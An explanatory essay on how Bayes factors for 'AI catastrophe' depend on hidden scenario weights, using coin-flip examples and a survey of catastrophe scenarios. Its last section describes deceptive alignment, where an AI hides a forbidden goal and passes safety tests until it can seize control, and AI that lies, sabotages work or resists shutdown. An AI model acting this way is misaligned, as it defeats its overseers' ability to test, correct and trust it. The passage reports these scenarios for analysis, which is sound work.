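# Bundled hypotheses and prior-dependence: what a Bayes factor for "AI catastrophe" can and cannot report

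## What does a Bayes factor report, and why share it instead of a probability?

A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A Bayes factor of 3 means the evidence was three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the rival. A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and a factor below 1 favours the rival. The name comes from Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for how beliefs should change with new evidence.

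People who argue about whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe usually share their probability of the catastrophe, often called "P(doom)", rather than a Bayes factor. Two people's probabilities can differ because they know different things, interpret the same evidence differently, or had very different starting probabilities before looking at any evidence. The probabilities alone do not show which of these reasons applies. Some writers on AI risk therefore advise people who disagree to exchange Bayes factors and let each person supply their own starting probability.

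### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare two probabilities. If a population holds one sick patient for every four healthy ones, the odds that a patient drawn from it is sick are 1:4, which is a probability of one in five. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, imagines testing such a patient. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients, but also for 30% of healthy ones. A positive result is three times as probable if the patient is sick, so the Bayes factor is 3, and the update is a single multiplication:

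posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Here, multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by the Bayes factor of 3 gives posterior odds of 3:4, or a probability of about 43%. The positive test has more than doubled the probability of sickness, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy. In a population with one sick patient for every 99 healthy ones, the same result would still have a Bayes factor of 3 but would raise the odds only to 3:99, or a probability of about 3%.

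Nate Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, writes the rule out for any two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and any evidence E, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

This follows from the more familiar form of Bayes' rule, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). When we divide the version for H₁ by the version for H₂, the overall probability of the evidence, P(E), cancels. This is convenient because P(E) is often the hardest quantity to estimate, since it depends on every hypothesis that might be true, including ones nobody has thought of.

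The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence given the claim. In everyday English, "likelihood" instead means the probability that the claim is true. In the medical example, the likelihood of a positive test given sickness is 90%, while the probability of sickness given a positive test is 43%. In the AI debate, the prior odds are the odds of catastrophe against no catastrophe before seeing the evidence, and the likelihoods are the probabilities of some observation in a world headed for catastrophe and in a world that is not.

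### Six flips of a coin

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis* bases most of its argument on a coin that is flipped six times and lands HHHHHT. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of six flips with probability 1/64, about 1.6%. A coin that lands heads five times in six produces this one with probability (5/6)⁵ × (1/6), about 6.7%. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a Bayes factor of about 4.3 in favour of the biased coin. The same calculation works for any other stated chance of heads.

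| Chance of heads | Probability of HHHHHT | Ratio to the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.01% | about 1/146 |
| 1/2 (fair) | 1.6% | 1 |
| 3/4 | 5.9% | 3.8 |
| 5/6 | 6.7% | 4.3 |
| 9/10 | 5.9% | 3.8 |
| 99/100 | 0.95% | 0.6 |

These numbers don't depend on anyone's prior. A reader who thought the fair coin and the 5/6 coin equally probable before the six flips ends at odds of 4.3:1 for the crooked one, or 81%. A reader who expected one crooked coin for every hundred fair ones ends at about 4%. The two readers reach very different conclusions, though they agree that the flips favor the crooked coin by a factor of 4.3.

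"The coin lands heads five times in six" is a simple hypothesis, because by itself it fixes one probability for the evidence. When both hypotheses are simple, the Bayes factor is also called the "likelihood ratio". "The coin favours heads" is not simple, because it is true whether the chance of heads is 3/4, 5/6 or 99/100, and HHHHHT has a different probability in each case. A hypothesis that is true if any one of several more specific hypotheses is true is a bundle, which statisticians call a composite hypothesis. The more specific hypotheses are its scenarios. The last row of the table shows one way a bundle can cause trouble. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 favours heads, but a tail within six flips is so unlikely from such a coin that HHHHHT counts against it relative to a fair one.

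### The case for sharing the ratio

*Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, a blog post by Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, states the advice in its title. In its example, Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is unfair, and both know that if it is unfair, it lands heads 75% of the time. Each flips the coin five times and updates correctly. Jane ends up 65% confident that the coin is unfair, and James 39%.

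Combining Jane's and James's evidence gives the right answer, 83%, while averaging their probabilities gives only 52%. Given their probabilities, Jane must have seen five heads, and James four heads and one tail. Nine heads in ten flips is much stronger evidence than either of them had alone. James's flips raised his probability from 20% to 39%, so they pointed the same way as Jane's, even though 39% looks like scepticism on its own.

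Jane and James could work this out only because each knew the other's prior. If they share Bayes factors, they don't need to know each other's priors. Jane reports that her flips were seven and a half times as probable from the unfair coin, and James reports two and a half times. The product is about 19, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1:4 gives about 5:1. If they instead multiplied their posterior odds, about 1.9:1 for Jane and 0.63:1 for James, they would wrongly get 1.2:1, or 55%, because they would have counted the sceptical prior twice. Salamon and Rayhawk describe the same error with exam results. A tester who adjusts each score towards a group average before reporting it may make that score a better estimate, but a reader who combines several adjusted scores will get a result too close to the average.

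They also give an example from conversation. One person thinks Jack is brilliant, and a friend says he is "moderately" smart, not extremely so. If the friend knows Jack well, the remark is a reason to think less of Jack. But the same remark is a reason to think more of him if the friend has met him once, was impressed, and is holding back only because most people are not brilliant.

Ratios from separate observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Otherwise, the same evidence counts twice. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a post about arguments over AI risk, points out how easily people break this rule. A sick patient whose first test missed the disease is more likely than other sick patients to get a second false negative from the same kind of test. Similarly, suppose a theory implied that training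 on human feedback was unlikely to control the behaviour of large language models. If that method works, confidence in the theory should fall. If a related fine-tuning method then works too, confidence should fall only a little further, because the first success made the second likely.

Yudkowsky extends the advice from conversations to scientific journals. The Bayesian, the character who speaks for him in the dialogue, wants papers to publish their raw data and some likelihoods calculated from it: "Not posteriors, never posteriors." He argues that a posterior is not the result of an experiment, because it depends on a prior and on all the other relevant evidence, and experimenters can't know that they have collected all of it. Another laboratory's paper could change the posterior next week without changing the first experiment's likelihoods. Readers could combine the two papers by multiplying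 their likelihood ratios, so ratios of 4 and 9 for the same hypothesis over the same rival would give 36.

He also criticizes the p-value, which most journals ask for. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some default hypothesis were true. For HHHHHT and a fair coin, it is 22% if the experimenter planned to flip six times, and about 3% if the plan was to flip until the first tail. By the usual 5% convention, the same six flips are statistically significant only under the second plan. The ratio of 4.3 is the same under both. An experimenter also gains little by flipping until the ratio looks good. Yudkowsky describes a simulation in which a fair coin, flipped up to 300 times, at some point produced 20:1 evidence for a 55% bias towards heads in only 1.4% of runs.

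A large ratio is still no verdict. After twenty flips, the hypothesis that somebody rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence beats the fair coin by about a million to one. Nobody should believe it, because a million other riggings were just as plausible beforehand, and the prior has to pay for picking out this one. The proposal leaves that part of the work to the reader. As *Report likelihoods, not p-values*, the main Arbital page on the subject, puts the division of labour, the journals stay objective and everyone multiplies the published likelihoods by their own priors. (Arbital was an online reference site, and the pages by Yudkowsky and Soares appeared there.)

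### What the claim of objectivity covers

The Bayesian in Yudkowsky's dialogue calls likelihood functions "objective facts about the data". This is right for the coin, as the definition on the Arbital page shows. A likelihood function lists the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis in a set. The table above is a small piece of one, and each row is a simple hypothesis that specifies the chance of heads. In the dialogue, effects of different sizes explicitly count as different hypotheses, because they give the exact observations different probabilities. Under the proposal, an experimenter would therefore publish the whole column of likelihoods rather than one number for "the coin favours heads".

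Someone still has to choose which hypotheses to list. *Report likelihoods, not p-values* calls this choice the only degree of freedom in the method, and notes that a list of fixed biases leaves out possibilities such as a coin that alternates between heads and tails. It recommends publishing the raw data as well, so that anyone with another hypothesis can calculate its likelihood. This works well for coins, because a new hypothesis about a coin specifies how probable each sequence of flips is.

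The textbook chapter *Bayesian Assessment of Hypotheses and Models* warns that a Bayes factor generally depends on the prior as well as the data, which is a standard point in statistics. The prior's influence disappears only when both hypotheses are simple.

Hypotheses in real research are often not simple. *Report likelihood ratios*, a post that argues for the practice, applies it to a dispute about whether productivity rises by a constant percentage each year (exponential growth) or by a constant amount (linear growth). Neither answer is a simple hypothesis until someone specifies the growth rate and the size of the random fluctuations, which the post does by fitting both models to the data. American figures since 1954 favor the linear model by a factor of about 50. The post then lets the size of the fluctuations change over time in both models, since the American economy has become less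 volatile, and the factor drops to about 1.56. A reader who began at even odds would end at 98% on the first calculation and 61% on the second. The two calculations used nearly the same data and the same names for the hypotheses, but each name covered a different set of possibilities in the second.

A second limit applies even to simple hypotheses. A coin's likelihoods come from arithmetic, but most likelihoods come from somebody's judgement. In the dialogue's murder example, Professor Plum is at first twice as likely as Miss Scarlet to be the killer. The victim turns out to have died of poison, which Plum would use 10% of the time and Scarlet 60%, so the odds fall to one to three. The multiplication is correct, but the 10% and the 60% are opinions, and a reader who knows Plum and Scarlet better may have other opinions. Lund and Iyer (2022) raise this kind of objection to expert testimony.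 They deny that Bayesian reasoning entitles a listener to multiply their own prior odds by an expert's ratio, because the ratio is the expert's own. So a ratio is objective when the hypotheses fix the probabilities and everyone can check the arithmetic, but "objective" is too strong a word for many reported ratios, even those that compare simple hypotheses.

### From coins to catastrophe

The advice has an obvious appeal in the AI debate. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies to a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a very pessimistic book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger multiplied probabilities for five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals other than the ones people intended. The reply objects that the blogger knows next to nothing about the experiences and priors behind Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism,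 and it favors discussing ideas over debating who has the right posterior.

A Bayes factor seems to let people share their view of the evidence separately from their priors. If one person starts at an 80% probability of catastrophe and another at 0.2%, and both accept a Bayes factor of 25 for everything they have learned since, they end at about 99% and 5%. Anyone who heard only the final figures would think they disagreed about the evidence, even though they agree about all of it.

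But to produce the 25, someone has to state how probable the evidence is if AI causes a catastrophe and how probable it is if AI does not. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* accepts using ratios without priors, provided people understand each hypothesis in enough detail to reason about a world where it is true. The post notes that this is trivial for biased coins and sick patients, but it is hard for someone's account of how smarter-than-human AI will arrive. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* is more pessimistic, and argues that people with rival frameworks can update in opposite directions on the same news about AI.

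The reply to the blogger also objects that his five stages describe only one route to catastrophe, and it names others, such as people using an obedient AI to build a biological weapon. Suppose researchers find that current models reliably do what their developers ask. That is roughly what one would expect if the catastrophe will come from such a weapon, and perhaps less so if it will come from a machine that escapes its makers' control. "The coin lands heads five times in six" is enough to calculate the probability of HHHHHT. Is "AI causes a catastrophe" enough to calculate the probability of the researchers' finding, or is it a claim like "the coin favours heads"?

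## Where does a prior enter the likelihood of a bundle?

"AI causes a catastrophe", like "the coin favours heads", covers more than one possibility. It includes both the biological weapon and the escaped machine, and the researchers' finding may be more probable in one case than in the other, so the claim alone does not fix the finding's probability. To calculate that probability, a person has to decide how probable each scenario is, assuming that AI causes a catastrophe. Those probabilities are also a prior, and because they are part of the likelihood, following the advice to leave priors out of the conversation does not remove them.

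### The averaging formula

Take a bundle B with three scenarios, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and suppose that whenever B is true, exactly one of them is true. We want the probability of some evidence E given B. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(E | B) = P(E and B) / P(B)

The evidence and the bundle can occur together in three separate ways, one for each scenario. The scenarios exclude one another, so the three probabilities add up:

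P(E and B) = P(E and S₁) + P(E and S₂) + P(E and S₃)

The product rule of probability then breaks up each term. The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, so P(E and S₁) = P(S₁) × P(E | S₁). This is uncontroversial, and Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, point out that Bayes' rule itself is only a rearrangement of the product rule. Substituting the three products and dividing by P(B) gives

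P(E | B) = P(S₁)/P(B) × P(E | S₁) + P(S₂)/P(B) × P(E | S₂) + P(S₃)/P(B) × P(E | S₃)

The fraction P(S₁)/P(B) is the share of the bundle's prior probability that belongs to S₁. Since S₁ cannot be true unless B is, this share is the probability of S₁ given B. It is the weight of the scenario, w₁. The three weights sum to one, and for any number of scenarios the result is

P(E | B) = Σ wᵢ × P(E | Sᵢ)

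The likelihood of a bundle is therefore a weighted average of the likelihoods of its scenarios. The derivation uses only the ordinary rules of probability, so calculating the probability of the evidence given the bundle requires the weights. They make no difference only if the evidence has the same probability under every scenario with nonzero weight. The scenarios must also exclude one another. If two of them could both come true, the sum would count the overlap twice, and "both happen" would have to become a separate scenario.

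Suppose "the coin favours heads" covers three coins, which land heads 3/4, 5/6 and 99/100 of the time. The sequence HHHHHT is 3.8, 4.3 and 0.6 times as probable from these coins as from a fair one. With equal weights, the Bayes factor for "favours heads" against "fair" is the average of these ratios, about 2.9. Someone who knows that most crooked coins in circulation are the 99/100 kind might instead give that coin a weight of 80% and the other two 10% each. Their Bayes factor for the same six flips would be about 1.3.

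### Prior odds and weights

Now let the rival be a bundle too. Call it A, with scenarios Tⱼ and weights vⱼ. Putting the averages into the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

P(B | E) / P(A | E) = P(B) / P(A) × [Σ wᵢ × P(E | Sᵢ)] / [Σ vⱼ × P(E | Tⱼ)]

The prior odds, P(B)/P(A), are outside the Bayes factor, so a reader can replace them without changing it, but the weights are part of it. The two are easy to confuse because both come from the same set of beliefs. Once someone has given a prior probability to every scenario on both sides, the ratio of the two sides' totals is the prior odds, and each scenario's probability divided by its side's total is its weight.

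Three invented readers, Ann, Bob and Cath, each have a starting probability for the fair coin and for each of the three crooked ones.

| | Fair | 3/4 | 5/6 | 99/100 | Total crooked | Bayes factor from HHHHHT | Crooked, after the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.9 | 81% |
| Bob | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% | 2.9 | 16% |
| Cath | 40% | 6% | 6% | 48% | 60% | 1.3 | 66% |

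Ann thinks a crooked coin is ten times as probable as Bob does, yet they get the same Bayes factor because both divide their belief in a crooked coin equally among the three kinds. Ann and Cath both give a crooked coin a prior probability of 60%, and they agree on the probability of HHHHHT from each coin, but they get different Bayes factors because Cath weights the three kinds differently. If Cath multiplies her own prior odds by Ann's Bayes factor of 2.9, she unknowingly adopts Ann's weights and ends at 81% instead of the 66% that her own beliefs imply.

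Weights also complicate multiplying ratios from separate observations. Suppose Ann flips the coin six more times and again gets HHHHHT. Multiplying 2.9 by 2.9 gives about 8.4, but the correct Bayes factor for all twelve flips is about 11. The first six flips cut the weight of the 99/100 coin from 33% to 7%, and the reweighted mixture of crooked coins predicts the second sequence better than the original mixture did. The flips are independent given any one coin but not given "the coin favours heads", because early flips carry information about which crooked coin it is. Salamon and Rayhawk's Jane and James could multiply their ratios because they had only one kind of unfair coin in mind.

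### Every bias at once

A coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, so a bundle called "biased" can contain infinitely many scenarios. The sum then becomes an integral, and the weights become a curve showing how the prior probability is spread over the range.

Suppose every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely if the coin is biased. Write θ for the chance of heads. A coin with chance θ produces HHHHHT with probability θ⁵(1 − θ), so

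P(HHHHHT | biased) = ∫₀¹ θ⁵(1 − θ) dθ = ∫₀¹ (θ⁵ − θ⁶) dθ = 1/6 − 1/7 = 1/42

A fair coin produces the sequence with probability 1/64. The Bayes factor is 1/42 divided by 1/64, or about 1.52. (The range includes the fair coin itself, at θ = 1/2, but a single point has no weight in an even spread.)

If "biased" covers only part of the range, we integrate over that part and divide by its width so that the weights still sum to one. The table gives the results for two narrower bundles and what each version of the hypothesis predicts before anyone flips the coin.

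| Meaning of "biased" | Chance that the first flip is heads | Chance of six heads in six flips | Bayes factor from HHHHHT, against fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 14% | 1.52 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 75% | 28% | 2.86 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.6 | 55% | 2.9% | 1.46 |

The widest bundle gives half its weight to coins that favour tails. Those coins hardly ever produce five heads in six flips and contribute only about 6% of the integral, so leaving them out nearly doubles the ratio. The narrowest bundle contains no coin that fits the data badly, but none that fits very well either, since even a coin that lands heads 60% of the time produces HHHHHT only twice as often as a fair one. The 5/6 coin fits best, producing HHHHHT 4.3 times as often as a fair coin, and no choice of weights can give a bundle a higher ratio than that.

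The three people who report these numbers saw the same flips and did the arithmetic correctly. Someone who heard only that the evidence favours "biased" by 1.52 or by 2.86 would think the three disagree about the evidence.

### Why Bayesian statisticians accept the weights

None of this is new in statistics. Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor in the 1930s, averaged over unknown quantities in this way, and so do Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery in their 1995 review of the method. Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder defended the practice on philosophical grounds in 2016. On this view the weights are part of the hypothesis, so "biased" is an incomplete hypothesis until the weights are specified.

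The table shows why this is reasonable. With its weights attached, each version of "biased" gives a definite probability to every sequence of flips, just as "lands heads five times in six" does. The versions also make different predictions. Someone who spreads the bias from 0.5 to 1 expects six heads in a row about ten times as often as someone who spreads it from 0.5 to 0.6. A statistician can test one version against the other, so it makes sense to treat them as two hypotheses with the same name. The Bayes factor then shows which hypothesis predicted the data better, and nobody has to ask whose prior it contains, because the weights are printed alongside the result.

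In *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, Danielle Navarro (2023) describes how Bayes factors appealed to her as a doctoral student in psychology, after she had read Kass and Raftery. Her field builds mathematical models of memory or categorisation, and each model has parameters, which are numbers whose values the theory leaves open. Each setting of the parameters is a scenario. If she didn't know which setting was right, it seemed she could take a weighted average of the likelihoods across settings and compare whole models as easily as simple hypotheses.

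Averaging also penalises a model for being too flexible, which Navarro calls a form of automatic Ockham's razor. The rigged coin from the previous section, which was favoured over the fair coin by about a million to one after twenty flips, can be turned into an extreme example. The bundle "somebody rigged the coin to produce some exact sequence" covers about a million possible sequences. If they are weighted equally, one scenario gives the flips a probability of 1 and all the others give them 0. The average is about one in a million, exactly the same as for a fair coin, so the Bayes factor is 1. This seems right, since a theory that would have fitted any result equally well should get no credit for fitting this one. Some statisticians would rather score a bundle by its best member, which needs no weights but would restore the million-to-one Bayes factor. However, the averaging penalty can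 grow without limit as the weights are spread over a wider range, a problem associated with Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley.

Navarro lost her enthusiasm for Bayes factors when she used them in practice. One of her early projects modelled how people judge similarity, using both continuous dimensions and yes-or-no features. Numbers, for instance, seem similar partly because of their size and partly because of arithmetic properties they share. She used approximate Bayes factors to decide how many dimensions and features a model should have. The penalties for adding a dimension and adding a feature turned out not to be comparable, which she attributed to her "kind of ad hoc" priors on the parameters. She got decent results in some cases but never found a version that worked in general. She came to suspect that even modest mistakes in a prior, especially in how it treats extreme values, could have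 very strange effects on a Bayes factor. She still finds Bayes factors useful when she understands the models and trusts both the prior and the approximations.

The statisticians' defence therefore works when somebody has stated the weights and has reasons for them. In arguments about AI, someone who announces a Bayes factor of 5 for "catastrophe" has usually not stated any weights. If the weights are part of the hypothesis, that person has not specified which hypothesis the 5 is for.

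### What is the likelihood of a family?

Many philosophers of science want an account of evidence that does without prior probabilities, and they run into the same difficulty. The law of likelihood seems to offer such an account. Under this law, evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable given the first. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, a paper about how objective the law is, reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober sees it at work in some of the greatest achievements of science, including Darwin's arguments for common ancestry and Eddington's use of an eclipse to support Einstein's theory of relativity.

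But the law of likelihood needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, and Malcolm Forster and Sober ask what the likelihood of a family of models could mean. Take the family of all straight lines through a cloud of data points. A particular line, together with an assumption about how far the points scatter around it, gives the data a probability. The claim that some straight line is right gives the data a probability only once someone adds how probable each line is. A Bayesian can therefore answer Forster and Sober's question by averaging the lines' likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities, but this doesn't help someone who adopted the law because they reject priors on principle.

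A hypothesis can be a bundle without looking like one. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* distinguishes statistical hypotheses from scientific ones. A statistical hypothesis, such as "the chance of heads is 1/2 and the flips are independent", fixes the probability of every outcome by its meaning. A scientific hypothesis, such as "the coin is evenly weighted", may do so only with further assumptions, such as that no machine built to produce heads is throwing the coin. "The coin is evenly weighted" therefore covers scenarios with and without such a machine. Giving the machine a weight of 1% would raise the probability of six heads in a row from 1.6% to about 2.5%.

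Nobody worries about such machines in an ordinary coin experiment, and according to the paper, much of the objectivity of likelihoods comes from this. Scientists often share enough theory, and enough beliefs about their instruments, to treat a scientific hypothesis as if it were a statistical one. A psychologist studying whether precognition exists can test whether a supposed psychic guesses coin flips better than chance, and her colleagues will mostly accept the substitution. On this account, likelihoods are more objective than priors because more scientists share them, and the difference is only one of degree.

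That standard is hard to meet for AI risk. According to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, people debating it generally can't agree on how to describe what has already happened in AI development, let alone on a theory that would explain it. If they don't share background assumptions, they have no agreed way to turn "AI causes a catastrophe" into a hypothesis with a definite likelihood.

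### An exchange on LessWrong

That post appeared under the name Max H in January 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum where many arguments about AI risk take place. In response to the common complaint that Bayesian reasoning requires people to choose a subjective prior, Max H argues that updating on evidence does not need priors. He says people can reason with the ratios alone and leave it to prediction markets and later events to settle what the starting and final probabilities should be. Max H concedes that deciding on the ratios also involves a lot of subjective judgement.

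A commenter replied that the post had missed the most important use of priors, which is for the unknown quantities within each model. Without those priors, nobody can compute the likelihood ratios. The commenter argued that choosing them is a harder problem than choosing prior probabilities for the rival models. The latter may not matter much, because anyone can look at the likelihood ratios and see how different priors would change the result.

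The commenter's example, which they describe as made up and possibly unrealistic, has three models of what American intelligence agencies are doing about AI development: leaving it alone, trying to speed it up, or trying to slow it down. The observation is that progress is fast at OpenAI and slow at Meta. All three models leave open how fast an average organisation progresses without interference and how much organisations differ. The two models with interference also leave open how much the agencies can affect progress and how much that effect varies between organisations.

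A reader may think that organisations left to themselves would rarely differ as much as OpenAI and Meta do, but that the agencies' influence could easily vary from one organisation to another. For this reader, the contrast is evidence of interference, and if they also consider Meta's slow pace normal, it is evidence that the agencies are helping OpenAI. For a reader who expects organisations to differ widely anyway, the contrast is little evidence for or against any of the three models. The commenter adds that the likelihoods can be very sensitive to such priors in ways that are not obvious.

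Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observed contrast has a probability of 20% if organisations naturally differ a lot, with or without secret help. If they naturally differ little, it has a probability of 12% with secret help and 2% without. A reader who gives "differ a lot" a weight of 10% gets a likelihood of 12.8% with secret help and 3.8% without, which is a Bayes factor of about 3.4. A reader who gives it 90% gets 19.2% and 18.2%, a factor of about 1.05. Although each reader uses the same weights for both hypotheses, the shared unknown doesn't cancel, because it changes the two likelihoods by different amounts.

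Max H's claim and the commenter's objection can be reconciled. Max H is right that ratios need no priors when each hypothesis is a single scenario, and a hypothesis as detailed as the post demands is close to one. But "AI causes a catastrophe" covers many scenarios, including an engineered plague and an escaped machine. To give it a single likelihood, a person must decide how much weight each scenario gets. Those weights are priors, so the commenter is right about what a ratio for "catastrophe" contains.

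## Which scenarios are bundled in "AI catastrophe" and in its denial?

Weighting the scenarios within "AI causes a catastrophe" requires a list of them, and the literature on AI risk contains several lists that don't match. Some authors sort catastrophes by who is responsible, some by speed, and some by whether anyone intended to kill. The mechanism matters most for calculating a likelihood, because it determines what people should expect to see before a catastrophe.

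### Takeover, with and without warnings

In the scenario that has dominated the debate, an AI system whose goals conflict with human ones seizes control. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind a covert version. A system smarter than its makers, with a goal they would not allow, has a reason to hide that goal until humans can no longer interfere. Writers on AI risk call this deceptive alignment. Such a system would pass its safety tests and follow instructions until it could seize control. A trustworthy system would also pass its tests and follow instructions, so good behaviour does little to distinguish a coming covert takeover from a future in which nothing goes wrong.

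In another version, AI systems lie, sabotage their work or resist shutdown while they are still too weak to win, and people fail to act on the warnings. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) has a category that fits this case, which covers AI that leads to extinction although humanity could have prevented it at every point. The paper does not call such AI "misaligned", because it uses that word only for powerful AI whose deployment makes human survival impossible.

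The timing of the warnings is uncertain too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, might be safe enough, and that catastrophic misalignment might arise only in more powerful successors. Someone who expects warnings before a takeover therefore also has to say which generation of systems they would appear in.

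### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people lose influence over economies and states as AI replaces them. No AI has to seize power, and every system involved might do exactly what its user asks. The paper argues that economies and states serve human interests largely because they need humans. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does all this work better, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in oil-rich states that depend little on taxing their populations.

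Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run industries outbid them. The years before relative disempowerment could look excellent, with rapid growth, less crime and better public services. To detect the change, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much popular content still comes from humans.

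Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustration of the accumulative case, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has ruined public debate, and small laboratories are using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

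Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, classes both accounts as gradual scenarios, but their predictions differ greatly. Under Kasirzadeh's scenario, we would expect a long series of visible crises with partial recoveries, while relative disempowerment could arrive through years of prosperity. "Gradual catastrophe" is therefore itself a bundle, and a calm, prosperous decade would be evidence against Kasirzadeh's scenario but compatible with relative disempowerment.

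### Whether misuse and war count

People could also use AI to cause the catastrophe on purpose, for example to set up a dictatorship. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that this seems to require an AI that is aligned well enough to obey them. Under the misuse scenario, one would therefore expect AI to be reliable and controllable beforehand, which is the opposite of what one would expect before a takeover with warnings.

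War is harder to classify. According to *Against racing to AGI*, nations that believe AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage have an incentive to attack rivals before the rivals get it. Such a war could start before anyone has built AGI, and people may reasonably disagree about whether AI caused it.

Published classifications give different answers on both:

- Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, cover events in which AI plays a part and all or almost all humans die. They divide these by whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody intended the killing, so both misuse and war count if they kill enough people.
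- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts misuse as one of three classes, beside misalignment and "systemic" risks that emerge from interactions between complex systems.
- Kasirzadeh traces the decisive pathway to a misaligned superintelligence, which leaves out deliberate misuse. Her accumulative scenario includes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and war as contributing causes.
- Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as an alternative to misuse, so misuse is a separate scenario for them.
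- *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a tree of outcomes in which existential risk from AI arises only if AI takes over. A plague that terrorists design with an obedient AI would fall on the "no existential risk from AI" side of the tree.

The categories also overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that many real risks combine several causes, and Kasirzadeh's blackout is both a cyberattack and the last step in a long decline. Using the averaging formula therefore requires a rule for assigning each case to one scenario. One workable rule is to classify each catastrophe by the step that made it irreversible, though people may disagree about which step that was.

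### How the definition changes the list

Even people who agree on the mechanisms may disagree about which outcomes are catastrophes. Much of the literature is about "existential" catastrophe, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several definitions of it. The narrowest is extinction, which Greaves thinks is best defined as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She doesn't limit it to the human species because a successor species, or even sentient AI, might have lives as valuable as ours.

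But extinction leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship in which most people live miserably. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, instead defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with permanent disempowerment, which they think would also destroy that potential. Applied to five outcomes, the three definitions give different lists:

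| Outcome | Extinction of intelligent, sentient life | Permanent disempowerment of humanity | Loss of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, and nothing of value follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI replaces humans, and its sentient successors flourish | No | Yes | Arguably not |
| Obedient AI keeps a cruel dictatorship in power for good | No | Yes, except for the rulers | Yes |
| An AI-triggered nuclear war leaves a few survivors at subsistence level for good | No | Arguable | Yes |
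| People stay prosperous but lose all influence to AI | No | Yes | Yes, according to Kulveit and colleagues |

None of these definitions specifies a cause, so misuse and war count whenever the outcome is bad enough. The second row would change under Critch and Tsimerman's definition, since all the humans are dead. People still disagree about this scenario. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space, in some versions to preserve something of humanity after people on Earth are gone.

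"Potential" also needs a definition. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has a 1% chance of being overthrown. If potential means the best future still possible, humanity has lost none of it, because the dictatorship could still fall. If potential means expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities, humanity has lost nearly all of it. Greaves prefers expected value for this reason. Kasirzadeh quotes another restriction from Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that are bad in total. A strict reading of this restriction would exclude the accumulative scenario.

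One definition of existential catastrophe that Greaves considers would cause particular trouble for a Bayes factor. It counts an event as an existential catastrophe if learning of the event greatly lowers the expected value of the future. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the public then finds out. Under this definition, the discovery is itself a catastrophe, although it only reveals one. Any sufficiently alarming evidence could then count as an instance of the catastrophe it is supposed to be evidence for. Its probability given "no catastrophe" would be zero, and the Bayes factor would be infinite. Greaves suggests asking instead what the event would cause, which removes the problem.

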